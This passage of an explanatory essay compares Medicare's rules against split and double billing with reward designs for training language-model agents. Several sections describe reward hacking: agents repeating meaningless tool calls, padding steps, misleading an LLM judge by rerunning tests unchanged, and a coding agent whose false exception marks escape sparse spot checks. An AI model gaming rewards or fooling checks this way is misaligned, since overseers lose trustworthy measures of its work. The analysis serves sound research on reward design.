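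The possible savings were small by Medicare's standards. The researchers calculated that if surgery centers and offices had separated procedures as rarely as hospitals did in 2017, Medicare would have saved about $12.5 million that year. That figure excludes the burdens on patients. Healio's *Different-day endoscopic procedures more common in physician offices* (2019) lists repeated needle sticks and sedation, inconvenience, and additional fees among the burdens of a second visit.

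### Good reasons to bring a patient back

Martin Makary, the study's senior author, objected to separating pairs of endoscopies for financial reasons, but told Healio that some do need to be separate for clinical reasons. A reader gave one such reason in a comment on a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog, NEJM (2009). Doing both procedures together may require more sedation at once, which is riskier for a patient with sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep.

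The same reader asked why doctors should earn less for same-day procedures if these are better for the patient but no easier for the doctor. A discount makes sense for work the doctor does only once, such as preparing and sedating the patient. If the discount is larger than that saving, the payer penalizes doctors for choosing the option that patients would usually prefer. Paying a little more for the second procedure could then cost less than paying for a second visit.

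Cataract surgery raises the same question, though there are stronger reasons for waiting between operations. Many patients need a new lens in both eyes, and Medicare pays half the usual fee for a second eye done on the same day. If the fee were $600 per eye, the surgeon would receive $900 for operating on both eyes in one day and $1,200 for operating on separate days.

But waiting between operations also protects the patient. If the surgeon operates on both eyes in one day, an infection could threaten the sight in both. After the first operation, the surgeon can see how well the new lens works and adjust the choice of lens for the second eye. A surgeon might therefore schedule two operations for safety or for income, and the claims would look the same either way.

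A change in payment would distinguish between these explanations better than a comparison of clinics. The American long-term care hospitals described earlier are a good model, because discharges jumped on the day an extra payment became available. For cataracts, Medicare could pay the full fee for the second eye in some regions and keep the discount in others. If same-day surgery then rose only where the discount had ended, the discount had been influencing surgeons' decisions. If it stayed rare everywhere, caution or habit would be the better explanation.

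## How well do rules against double payment work?

The most direct response to a split bill is to refuse part of it. Medicare has done this automatically since 1996, and researchers who train language models have adopted similar rules. These rules can stop splits that someone has anticipated and that software can recognize. But they need constant revision, and they sometimes block payment for separate work, so payers have to allow exceptions, which providers can use to get paid twice.

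### Medicare's claim edits

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has a system of claim edits called the National Correct Coding Initiative. The system checks what one provider bills for one patient on one day. The *Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative Policy Manual* (2026) describes three types of edit.

Procedure-to-procedure edits list pairs of codes that a provider normally shouldn't bill together. If a provider bills both codes of a pair, Medicare pays the "column one" code and denies the "column two" code. CMS's *Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative Correspondence Language Manual* (2026) gives an example from heart surgery. Code 33611 covers the repair of a defect, and code 33612 covers the same repair plus that of an obstruction. A surgeon who billed both would be charging twice for the defect repair, so Medicare pays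 only for 33612.

Medically unlikely edits limit how many units of one service Medicare will pay for in a day. CMS sets each limit at the highest number that appears on the vast majority of correct claims. Add-on code edits apply to extra work that doctors almost always do alongside a main procedure. Medicare pays for the extra work only if it also pays for a main procedure.

Software can apply all three because they don't require clinical judgment. A denial means the provider used the wrong codes, whether or not the patient needed the care.

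Software can't always tell one job from two, because both can be billed with the same pair of codes. If a doctor takes a sample from one growth and removes a different one, these are separate procedures. If the doctor samples and removes the same growth, the sample is often just part of the removal.

CMS therefore lets providers override some edits with a modifier, a two-character addition to a code that explains special circumstances. According to AAPC, an association of medical coders, each pair of codes has an indicator. A 0 means Medicare will never pay for both codes, a 1 means it will if the provider adds an accepted modifier, and a 9 means CMS has deleted the edit.

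### Two vaccines on one day

A pair of vaccine codes shows how an edit works and how it can go wrong. From July 1, 2025, a CMS edit paired code 90480, for giving a COVID-19 vaccine, with code G0008, for giving a flu vaccine, and put the COVID-19 code in column one.

Suppose a patient gets both vaccines at a clinic that September, and the clinic bills both codes. Medicare's software finds the pair, pays for the COVID-19 shot and denies the claim for the flu shot. If the clinic adds an accepted modifier to show that the services were separate, Medicare pays for both. If the patient comes back for the flu shot the next day, the edit doesn't apply.

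In October 2025, CMS withdrew the edit retroactively and gave its contractors 30 business days to reprocess the affected claims. It probably withdrew the edit because giving two vaccines is two separate services, even in a single visit.

CMS had made a similar mistake in July 2023, when it introduced edits for two kinds of drug test and for several spinal surgery codes. It withdrew both sets about three months later and had contractors adjust the claims. Providers have good reason to report a faulty edit because they lose money every time it applies.

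### Keeping up with new codes

CMS updates its edits every quarter. In April 2026, it added 3,759 code pairs and deleted 4,863, according to *Quarterly code edits are out* (Scott, 2026). It also added 121 unit limits, deleted 85 and revised seven. One revision cut the limit for obesity counseling from two 15-minute units a day to one, so a doctor who counsels a patient for half an hour can now bill for only 15 minutes.

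More than a third of the new pairs were for temporary codes that cover emerging technology, and CMS can't write an edit for a code that doesn't exist yet, so this turnover doesn't mean that the old edits had failed. But the work of writing edits grows quickly with the number of codes. A system with 10,000 codes has about 50 million possible pairs, and someone has to decide which of them are suspicious.

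Checking pairs can also miss a split into many pieces. One group of edits denies payment for an individual blood test if the laboratory also bills a panel that includes it. If the laboratory leaves out the panel code and lists all 14 tests separately, these edits don't apply because the claim doesn't contain the pair. Medicare addressed such splits in the separate instruction it gave its contractors in 2019.

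CMS acknowledges that the edits don't cover every type of unbundling. It requires providers to use the correct codes even when no edit would stop them from using the wrong ones.

The total value of the items Medicare denies is a poor measure of how much the edits save. It leaves out split bills that providers never sent because they knew about an edit. It also includes claims such as the flu shots, where Medicare saved money only by refusing to pay for separate work. The true saving could therefore be higher or lower than that total.

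### Modifier 59

Modifier 59 is probably the best-known way to override an edit. Providers use it to tell Medicare that a procedure was distinct from the others they did that day.

*Use of Modifier 59 to Bypass Medicare's National Correct Coding Initiative* (2005) is an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Its main finding, as quoted by Physicians Practice, was that 40% of the code pairs that providers billed with modifier 59 in fiscal year 2003 did not meet Medicare's requirements, at an estimated cost of $59 million.

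Many of these failures may not have been splits. Part B Insider's *Prepare For Audits Of Modifiers 25 And 59* (2005) reports that a quarter of the claims lacked enough documentation. Incomplete documentation doesn't prove that the doctor did only one procedure. If that quarter is part of the 40%, about 15% of the claims failed for some other reason.

A parallel audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General examined modifier 25, which lets a doctor charge for an office visit on the same day as a procedure. Professional coders compared a sample of claims with patients' medical records and found that 35% of the claims Medicare allowed in 2002 did not meet its requirements, at a cost of $538 million. Each audit covered only claims that used the modifier it examined, so neither shows how many splits the edits prevented. Both audits are also more than 20 years old, so they are weak evidence of how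 common misuse is today.

Still, the audits show why overrides are a weak point. The software can't determine whether two procedures were distinct, so it relies on the provider, who earns more by saying they were. The provider can also find out in advance where an override will work. Palmetto GBA's *National Correct Coding Initiative*, a guide from one of Medicare's contractors, explains that CMS's public tables list the modifier indicator for every pair.

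The Inspector General recommended that Medicare pay only when the provider attaches modifier 59 to the correct code of the pair, but closed the recommendation as unimplemented in January 2024. Medicare does ignore modifier 59 and four related modifiers for some codes, which are listed in *National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI)*, a guide from another contractor, Noridian. This stops providers from misusing the modifiers on those codes, but it also removes the exception for providers with a good reason to use them.

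CMS keeps some unit limits confidential, which makes it harder for providers to bill right up to them. Secrecy would be less useful against an agent in training, because the agent makes thousands of attempts and can learn where a hidden limit is from the point at which extra units stop earning reward.

### A lower fee for the second procedure

A payer can also reduce the second payment instead of refusing it, as Medicare does for a second cataract operation on the same day. CMS's *Medicaid National Correct Coding Initiative Policy Manual* (2026) explains that preparation and aftercare often overlap when a doctor does several procedures in one session.

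The size of the reduction determines whether the doctor gains by using two sessions. Let $F$ be the usual fee for the second procedure, $d$ the fraction the payer pays when it is in the same session, and $s$ the cost the doctor saves by combining the two. Separate sessions earn the doctor more when

$$(1-d)F > s.$$

Suppose the usual fee for a second procedure is $400, the payer pays half when both procedures are done in one session, and combining them saves the doctor $120. The doctor loses $200 in fees by combining them, so separate sessions are worth $80 more to the doctor. If the payer reduced the fee by 30% instead, the loss in fees would equal the $120 saved, and the doctor would have no financial reason to prefer either option.

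No single percentage can make the fee neutral in every case, because the saving varies between procedures, doctors and patients. The formula also leaves out the burden of a second visit on the patient, so even a neutral fee gives the doctor no financial reason to spare the patient that visit.

Claim edits create a stronger version of this incentive. If an edit allows no override for a pair of codes, Medicare pays nothing for the second code on the same day but the full fee on another day. CMS forbids doctors to move services to another date to avoid an edit if the move inconveniences patients or increases their risks. But the edits compare only codes from the same day, so they can't enforce this rule.

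An agent would have the same reason to wait. Suppose a designer halves the reward for a second event if it happens too soon after the first. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the full reward received $m$ steps later is worth $\gamma^m$ times as much as the full reward now. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the delayed reward is worth more than the halved one for any wait of up to 68 steps, so an agent with no better use for those steps will wait.

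### A cap on the reward for tool calls

A designer who wants an agent to practice using a tool can reward each call but limit the total, much as Medicare limits units per day. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, uses the reward

$$\min(1,\ 0.1\,n),$$

where $n$ is the number of turns with a valid tool call. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. The team wanted to prevent the model from repeating meaningless calls for reward.

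The cap prevents tool calls from outweighing the answer. A wrong answer with ten calls earns 0 points in total, while a correct answer with no calls earns 1. But a wrong answer with ten calls still earns one point more than a wrong answer with none. Splitting a program also earns more, because a model gets 0.1 points for running it whole and 1 point for running it in ten pieces, one per turn.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve math problems with a tool that runs code. Without a reward for tool calls, the model's code often failed, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text instead. With the reward, it learned to use the tool but then took more and more turns. Eventually it ran out of room before giving its final answer, and its accuracy fell.

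The team's solution was to phase the reward out. They multiplied it by

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\pi t}{T} + 1\right),$$

where $t$ is the training step and $T$ the step at which the reward reaches zero. With $T = 200$, the reward has its full weight at the start, half at step 100 and none from step 200 onward. The model kept using the tool after the reward had gone. A temporary event reward can therefore teach a useful skill, as long as the designer removes it before the model learns to overuse it.

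### Credit only for new progress

A designer can give credit for each piece of progress only once, instead of capping the total. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCPO, a method that uses this rule to give partial credit to failed attempts.

The agents made several attempts at each task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. If any attempt succeeded, SCPO used the longest successful one as a reference. A separate language model then compared each step of a failed attempt with each step of the reference and scored their similarity from 0 to 1.

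Suppose the reference has four steps: open the fridge, take an apple, heat it and put it on the table. A failed attempt opens the fridge three times and then takes the apple. If every match earned credit, opening the fridge would pay three times. Under SCPO, a step earns credit only if it matches a point in the reference beyond every point that has already earned credit. The fridge therefore pays once at most. A match with similarity $M$ that meets this condition earns

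$$\frac{\max(0,\ M-\lambda)}{1-\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a baseline that the designer chooses. A perfect match earns 1, and a match at or below the baseline earns nothing. Dividing the work into smaller steps doesn't help if the pieces all match the same step of the reference.

Removing the once-only rule lowered the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 93.7% to 90.1%. The evidence for a benefit is weak, because each figure is an average of only three training runs and the standard deviations were 4.1 and 1.6 points. The effect also varied by task. Without the rule, success fell from 90.9% to 77.8% on chores that involve placing two objects, but rose from 96% to 100% on chores that involve placing one.

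Xu and colleagues attribute the overall drop to the agent earning credit for repeating familiar steps. That is plausible, but the comparison measured success, not how often the agent repeated itself.

The rule also depends on recognizing when two steps are the same. Xu and colleagues warn that their method can match steps that sound alike but have different effects. Medicare's vaccine edit similarly classified two separate services as overlapping. In early experiments on math and code, SCPO did not clearly improve results, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the scoring model being unable to distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

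Using the longest successful attempt as the reference leaves some room for padding, because a reference with more steps has more points at which a failed attempt can earn credit. Before comparing attempts, SCPO removes invalid steps and steps that do nothing, which should help. Using the shortest successful attempt would leave less room for padding, but it lowered success to 91.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that it discouraged the agent from exploring.

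### Credit only for an unbroken run

Another option is to fix the rewarded steps in advance and require the model to complete them in order. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for hard math problems. A separate language model turned a known solution to each problem into four questions with checkable answers, ending with the original problem. The model being trained answered all four in one attempt.

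If $r_j$ is 1 when answer $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the number of answers that earn credit is

$$k = \max\{\,j : r_1 = r_2 = \dots = r_j = 1\,\},$$

or 0 if the first answer is wrong. A model that gets the first, second and fourth answers right earns credit for only two. The rule is meant to stop it from skipping the intermediate work and collecting rewards for later answers.

The model can't gain by splitting its work because the list of questions is fixed. The unbroken-run rule adds protection against skipping.

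Jiang and colleagues compared three ways to reward Qwen3-4B-Base for these attempts. In all three, the model was also trained on the original problems without the extra questions. It averaged 44.2% on five math benchmarks with the unbroken-run rule, 43.9% when only the answer to the original problem counted, and 41.9% when each correct answer earned credit regardless of the others.

The rule raised the score by 2.3 points, mostly by undoing the harm from rewarding the intermediate answers. Rewarding those answers under the rule scored only 0.3 points higher than ignoring them. Ordinary training averaged 40.3%, and most of the improvement over it came without any intermediate rewards.

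Requiring an unbroken run of correct answers can also deny credit for good work. If the model misses the second question but solves the original problem, it earns credit only for the first answer. Jiang and colleagues note that one ambiguous question can block credit for everything after it. Their practice attempts without the extra questions reduce this problem, because a correct final answer always earns credit in them.

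### A budget for tool calls

A designer may know roughly how many tool calls a task needs even when the task has no fixed list of steps. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget of tool calls. Part of the reward was the share of necessary calls that the agent made, which on its own encourages extra calls. The budget allows a few unnecessary calls, whereas the F1 rewards described earlier penalize every one.

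If a task needs $n$ calls, the budget is

$$B = n + \lceil \beta n \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. An agent that makes $c$ calls incurs the penalty

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ c-B)}{B}.$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.5, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six, and an agent that makes twelve calls incurs a penalty of 0.5.

They trained Qwen3-4B with this budget, with no penalty, and with a strict budget that allowed only the necessary number of calls ($\beta = 0$). The table shows the scores on three tool-use benchmarks.

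| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| No penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Strict budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Budget with room for extra calls | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

The strict budget did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks. Abdelaziz and colleagues explain that complex tasks can require calls to explore or gather information, and a strict budget penalizes these too. Medicare's unit limits allow for unusual patients for a similar reason. But the extra allowance applies to every case, so an agent that needs only four calls can make two useless ones without penalty.

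The penalty for going over the budget is also small. It has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so on a four-call task each call beyond the sixth lowers the reward by 0.0125 points. Finding another necessary call adds 0.125. Considering only these two parts, an extra call is worth trying if it has more than a 10% chance of being one the agent still needs. The full reward discourages some of these guesses in other ways, for example by giving a bonus for the share of calls that use the right tools.

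Like the F1 rewards, this method needs a list of the correct calls for every training task.

### Penalties for repeated commands

An agent cannot earn extra reward from a check that can only take reward away. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) added such a check to the training of software agents in *Lean4AgenticRL*. An agent gained 1 point for completing the task and lost 1 point for failing. It could also gain or lose up to 0.5 points for each stage of the work, such as finding the cause of a bug or testing a repair.

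A language model helped judge the stages, and the agent could mislead it. For example, if a stage called for repeated attempts at a repair, the agent could run the same test several times without changing anything. The researchers therefore listed suspicious patterns, including consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing, and gave any step that matched a pattern a reward of −1 or lower. In a successful attempt, a step in an approved stage normally earned 1.5 points, so matching a pattern lowered its reward by at least 2.5 points.

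After 30 steps of training with these checks, Qwen-3.5-9B solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 49.4% after 30 steps without them. Before training, it solved 44.0%.

This is the best evidence here that a rule against repetition changes behavior, because it also includes counts of the agent's actions. The agent trained without the checks repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training, and it made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with them. With the checks, such repetition almost disappeared.

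The count can miss some repeats because the researchers used the same checks for counting as for training. An agent that learned to repeat itself in a way those checks don't cover would appear to have stopped. This happened to Cheng and colleagues, whose language model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. But the higher success rate in *Lean4AgenticRL* suggests that its agent didn't simply replace one kind of useless command with another, at least over 30 training steps.

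The checks could also penalize reasonable behavior. A programmer might run the same command twice to see whether a server has started, and an agent that did so could lose reward. When Medicare wrongly denies a claim for a flu shot, the clinic can appeal, and CMS can correct the check that rejected it. But an agent in training just learns to avoid repeating the command, so the designer has to look for these mistakes without any reports of them.

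### Letting the coding agent claim an exception

The company that gives its coding agent 3 points per ticket could combine these ideas. Suppose it gives no points for a second ticket that changes the same file on the same day. A file sometimes contains two unrelated faults, so the company lets the agent mark a ticket as a separate fault and still earn the 3 points. This exception works like modifier 59, and the agent can use it to collect 6 points for one repair split into two tickets.

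The company could check some of the marked tickets by hand and fine the agent for false ones. If it checks a fraction $p$ of them, withholds the 3 points for any false mark and deducts a further $L$ points, cheating loses reward on average when

$$L > \frac{3(1-p)}{p}.$$

The fine has to be more than 57 points at a checking rate of 5%, and more than 9 at 25%. If a provider weighs likely gains against likely losses, a payer can make up for rare checks with large fines.

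Checking a small share of marks may not work under group-relative training. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a repair, four honest and four with one false mark each, and the company checks 5% of marks at random. In about 81% of such groups, it checks none of the false marks. The dishonest attempts then earn 6 points each and the honest ones 3, so each dishonest attempt scores one standard deviation above the group average and training reinforces it.

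In most of the other groups, the company catches one false mark. However large the fine, dividing by the standard deviation keeps the fined attempt within about 2.6 standard deviations of the average, the same limit as for gains from splitting. The three dishonest attempts that are not caught also end up above the average.

Over many such groups, training would favor false marks even with an enormous fine. In this example, the company would have to check about a quarter of the marked tickets before training discouraged false marks. The company could also stop dividing by the standard deviation, as the Youtu-Agent Team did for other reasons, so that a larger fine would have a larger effect.

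## Does paying once for the whole job stop the splitting?

When Medicare pays one price for a knee replacement and the recovery after it, a hospital can't earn more by dividing that care into more billed items. But the hospital may still gain by billing separately for care just before or after the period the price covers, by starting more episodes of care, by doing less in each one, or by choosing patients who will probably cost less than the price. An agent that earns one outcome reward per task has similar options, and it may rarely earn the reward.

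### How Medicare sets a bundled price

Medicare tested bundled payment for hip and knee replacements from April 2016 to the end of 2024 in a program called Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR). An episode of care began with the hospital stay for the operation and ended 90 days after discharge. It included the surgeon's fee, nursing and rehabilitation, and any return to the hospital, unless the care was obviously unrelated.

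According to *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021), Medicare set the target price by taking a weighted average of past spending at the hospital and across the region, then subtracting a small discount. Regional spending had a weight of one third in the first two years, and its weight was due to rise to 100% in the last two. A price based on a hospital's own past spending rewards it for reducing that spending, whereas a regional price also rewards hospitals that already had low spending.

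Nobody received a single check for the whole episode. The surgeon, the nursing facility and the hospital all kept billing for their own services, and at the end of the year Medicare compared the hospital's average episode with the target price. If $b$ is the target price, $y$ the total that everyone billed for an average episode, and $h$ the hospital's own part of that total, the hospital ended up with

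$$h + (b - y).$$

If the hospital split one of its own services and billed $300 more, the total would rise by $300, so the hospital's income would stay the same. If the surgeon did the same, the surgeon would keep the $300 and the hospital would lose it. The bundle therefore removed the gain from splitting only for the hospital, but it gave the hospital a reason to watch what everyone else billed.

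The formula applied only within limits. According to *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement* (Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues, 2018), first-year bonuses were capped at 5% of the target price, and hospitals that exceeded the target paid no penalty. By the fifth year, bonuses and penalties were each due to be capped at 20%. A hospital over its target in the first year could keep any extra money it billed, just as under fee-for-service. But it had little opportunity to bill extra, because Medicare had paid a fixed price for the hospital stay itself since the 1980s.

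To receive a bonus, a hospital also needed a quality score of at least 5 out of 20, based on complications and patients' ratings. The first year's scores came almost entirely from data collected before the program, so hospitals could do little to change them.

### What happened in the joint-replacement trial

CMS made the program mandatory and chose the participating areas by lottery, which is rare for a payment change. It assigned 75 of 196 eligible metropolitan areas to the bundle and 121 to ordinary payment, then released eight of the 75 under revised criteria. Finkelstein and colleagues compared the two groups in the first year. *Two-year evaluation of mandatory bundled payments for joint replacement* (Barnett, Wilcock and colleagues, 2019) compared how each group had changed since 2015.

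| Effect of the bundle | First year (Finkelstein and colleagues) | First two years (Barnett and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged to a nursing or rehabilitation facility | 2.9 percentage points lower | 2.5 percentage points lower |
| Medicare spending per episode, before bonuses | $453 lower, not significant | $1,084 lower |
| Medicare spending per episode, after bonuses | No significant difference | $212 lower |
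| Complications | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Number of joint replacements | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Hospitals changed what they did, but Medicare returned most of the savings to them. Of the $1,084 in savings that Barnett and colleagues found, $872 went back to hospitals as bonuses, which left a saving of 0.7%. Einav and colleagues found that the mandatory program had effectively no impact on government spending once they included the bonuses.

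Nearly all the savings came from care after discharge. Spending fell by $527 per episode at nursing facilities and by $227 at rehabilitation hospitals. Payments for professional services, where split bills from surgeons would appear, fell by only $37, which could easily be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that a hospital responsible for the total cost will cut care it considers optional. If patients didn't need that care, the bundle reduced padding. The trial is weaker evidence about fragmentation, because neither study counted split bills, the hospital stay already had one price, and surgeons were still paid per service.

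Dialysis is a more direct example, because the clinic that receives the bundled payment also gives the treatment. Until 2011, Medicare paid clinics separately for injected drugs, including drugs for anemia. It then included them in the price of each dialysis session, which turned the drugs from a source of income into a cost. Clinics used much less of the anemia drugs afterwards. But doctors had already begun to use less after safety warnings, and in June 2011 the Food and Drug Administration recommended more cautious dosing, so the bundle can't explain the whole decline. Medicare also continued to pay per session, so clinics still had an incentive to provide more sessions.

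### When hospitals can leave

In 2018, Medicare made CJR voluntary in 33 of the 67 areas, choosing those where joint replacements had cost the least. Almost three quarters of the 205 hospitals that could now leave did so, according to the American Hospital Association (2018).

Einav and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to stay if their episodes were already cheap compared with the target price. In their model, the bundle reduced spending by about $250 per episode on average, while the standard deviation of spending between hospitals was about $5,000. Whether a hospital made money therefore depended much more on its initial spending than on what it changed, and a hospital that already spent little could collect bonuses without changing anything.

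The Commonwealth Fund's *How Hospitals Respond to Incentives in Bundled Payment Models for Joint Surgery* summarizes a study by Wilcock and colleagues that found the same pattern. Among hospitals with the most expensive patients, 93.3% left, compared with 51.8% of those with the least expensive.

The two studies disagree about whether the hospitals that had saved the most were more likely to leave. Wilcock and colleagues found that they were, while Einav and colleagues found that hospitals with larger reductions were more likely to stay. Both could be partly right if expensive hospitals saved more dollars than cheap ones but still couldn't get below the regional price. Either way, Medicare loses money when it pays bonuses to hospitals that would have been cheap anyway.

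This happened on a larger scale in BPCI Advanced, a voluntary program that covered many conditions. Health Capital Topics' *Study Questions Sustainability of Voluntary Bundled Payments* describes a 2026 study by Ryan and colleagues that compared 883 participating hospitals with 1,772 others. The participants reduced spending by an average of $324 per episode but received $1,119 in incentive payments. Medicare lost a net $171 million from 2018 to 2021.

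In 2021, Medicare stopped letting hospitals pick individual conditions and began adjusting target prices afterwards to match national spending trends. Medicare saved $246 million that year, but many participants left. Just as hospitals could pick conditions, an agent that can choose its own tasks could pick the easy ones if every task earns the same reward.

### A mandatory program from 2026

Medicare's newest bundle gives most hospitals less choice about taking part. CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model* describes TEAM, a mandatory five-year program that began in January 2026. TEAM covers joint replacements, heart bypasses, hip and thigh fractures, spinal fusions and major bowel surgery at about 741 hospitals in 188 areas.

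*The next generation of Medicare bundled payments* (2024, updated September 2026), from the consulting firm Milliman, explains the rules. An episode of care starts with a hospital stay or an outpatient operation and continues for 30 days after discharge or the operation. CMS bases the target price on three years of regional spending, weighted toward recent years, and adjusts it for patients' risk. A quality score can change a bonus by up to 10% and a repayment by up to 15%, depending on how much financial risk the hospital has taken on.

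Hospitals can avoid penalties in the first year, and those that serve many poor patients can avoid them for three years. CMS expects to save $481 million over the five years. The American Hospital Association argues that hospitals have little room to save, because more than 71% of the cost in four of the five categories comes from the initial hospital stay.

TEAM also has a rule for overlapping bundles. From 2028, an operation during an episode under CJR-X, a newer joint-replacement program, won't start a TEAM episode. CJR had a similar problem with patients who needed two new knees, and it excluded an episode if the patient had another joint replacement before that episode ended.

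### Moving work outside the bundle

Suppose a hospital plans a $500 scan for a patient who is about to have a knee replaced. Inside the bundle, the scan adds $500 to the hospital's bill but takes $500 off its bonus. If the hospital does the scan before the episode begins, it keeps the whole $500.

Medicare has long had a rule against this for ordinary hospital stays. The price of a stay includes any diagnostic tests and related treatment that the hospital, or a clinic it wholly owns or operates, provides in the three days before admission. But a hospital can still bill separately for tests if it schedules them a week before an elective operation, and an independent clinic can bill for them at any time. Early testing can also be medically justified, because a surgeon may need the results in time to cancel the operation.

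The end of the bundle creates the same incentive to delay care. CMS found that 75% of spending in the 90 days after discharge in BPCI Advanced came in the first 30 days. It ended TEAM episodes at 30 days, which left the remaining quarter outside the bundle, so a hospital can bill separately for a follow-up procedure on day 31. Extending the bundle would remove this opportunity but make the hospital pay for more illnesses unrelated to the operation. Einav and colleagues point out that a narrower bundle could let Medicare match prices more closely to costs, but it would also leave more services to bill separately.

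A hospital can also move a patient into the bundle when the bundled price is generous. In 2018, Medicare began paying for outpatient knee replacements, which involve no overnight hospital admission, but CJR did not cover them until October 2021. Post, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital–Physician Integration and the Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Program*, found that knee replacement patients in CJR areas were 4.6 percentage points less likely to have the surgery as outpatients. The researchers had expected hospitals to use outpatient surgery to escape the risk of penalties.

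Wilcock and colleagues also found that hospitals in the mandatory areas favored inpatient surgery and tended to treat healthier patients. A healthy patient admitted to the hospital will probably cost less than the target price, so the hospital can earn a bonus, although outpatient surgery would cost Medicare less. Savings from the program fell from $976 per episode in the second year to a nonsignificant $331 in the fourth. These responses explained most of the decline in the mandatory areas.

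But the difference in knee surgery continued after October 2021, when the bundle began to cover outpatient operations, so their earlier exclusion may not have caused all of it. Post and colleagues found that 46% of hospitals in CJR areas did outpatient joint replacements in 2018, compared with 61% in control areas. Some CJR hospitals may have been slower to set up outpatient surgery.

### Splitting one episode into two

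A hospital paid one price per stay can earn a second payment by discharging a patient and then readmitting them. Germany pays hospitals this way, but requires them to combine two stays into one bill if the patient returns within a set time and both stays belong to the same basic payment group, or if the patient returns with a complication of the treatment.

China also pays many hospitals per case, and national regulations that took effect in 2021 forbid them from splitting a stay. A ban covers more ways of splitting a stay than a fixed time limit does, but an inspector has to judge whether the first discharge was medically reasonable. These rules show that governments take this kind of splitting seriously, but they don't show how often it happens.

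Dentists in England can split a course of treatment into several. Under the contract introduced in 2006, a dentist earned three units of activity for a course that included fillings, whether the patient needed one filling or six. A dentist who filled three teeth in one course earned three units, but could earn nine by filling them in three separate courses.

In late 2022, the National Health Service raised the payment to five units for a course with at least three fillings or extractions. This reduced the gain from splitting but didn't remove it, since three courses could still earn nine units. Patients often have good reasons to return, such as a tooth that starts to hurt after the first course ends. The health service limits what patients pay when they need similar treatment again within two months, but that rule doesn't by itself stop the dentist from earning more units.

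### Does paying per episode lead to more episodes?

A profitable price per episode could encourage surgeons to operate on more people. Medicare's earlier voluntary program for joint replacements showed little sign of this. Between 2011 and 2015, the number of operations per 1,000 Medicare patients rose by 4.4% in markets with a participating hospital and by 3.8% in markets without one. After adjustment, the difference was 0.32% and not statistically significant.

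Finkelstein and colleagues and Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in volume under CJR either. But joint replacement is major surgery, and a surgeon can't divide one knee into several operations. The results are therefore only weak evidence that a price per episode would be safe for work that is easier to divide, such as dental care.

In contrast, Post and colleagues found fewer operations when they followed patients with newly diagnosed hip or knee arthritis for a year. Patients in CJR areas were 1.9 percentage points less likely to have a joint replaced, a drop of about 15% from the average rate of 13%. Post and colleagues suggest that hospitals operated less often to avoid financial risk.

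That estimate is less certain than the lottery suggests. The researchers left out the areas where CJR became voluntary, which had lower historical costs, but kept all 104 control areas. They also had no operation rates from before the program, whereas Barnett and colleagues measured changes from that baseline. About 45% of the CJR patients lived in the Northeast, compared with 21% of the controls. Adjusting for region helps, but surgeons in the two groups of areas may still have differed before CJR began.

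### Less care, and cheaper patients

A fixed price removes the reward for necessary care as well as unnecessary care. Barnett and colleagues found no increase in complications, deaths or return visits to the hospital, and readmissions fell by 0.6 percentage points. Many of the patients who went home instead of to a nursing facility therefore seem to have done so safely.

But claims data don't show whether patients were in pain or could climb the stairs. If a hospital sends a patient home early and a daughter has to take two weeks off work, Medicare records only a saving. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the program could have harmed patients in ways they didn't measure.

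Hospitals also had a reason to avoid costly patients, because the target price was adjusted for little beyond the type of admission and whether the patient had broken a hip. The share of patients in the highest-risk quarter didn't change significantly in the first two years, but the share who had originally joined Medicare because of a disability fell by 0.6 percentage points, or 3.8% of its earlier level. This was one of many secondary results and could be chance, but it is the kind of change the incentive would produce. Wilcock and colleagues also found that hospitals later treated healthier patients, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

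Some hospitals are less able to choose their patients. Kim, Meath and colleagues (2019) found in *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes* that hospitals with many disadvantaged patients cut spending about as much as others did. These hospitals still received bonuses less often, because they needed larger cuts to reach the target.

The voluntary program shows less sign of selection. Only one of 20 patient characteristics changed differently at participating hospitals, which treated slightly fewer people who had previously stayed in a nursing facility. Hospitals that volunteer may already have patients who suit the price, so they have less reason to change whom they treat.

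### One reward for the finished task

An outcome reward gives an agent the same total however many steps it takes. If a customer-service agent earns 1 point for changing a flight correctly, it earns that point whether it makes four tool calls or forty, so splitting a call into several smaller ones doesn't increase its reward.

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single reward for the whole job. The agents talked to customers simulated by a language model and used tools to look up and change records in a real database. An agent earned 1 point if it completed the customer's request under the company's rules and 0 otherwise. The researchers argue that this lets agents find different routes to the right result and makes it harder to exploit rewards for the format of tool calls.

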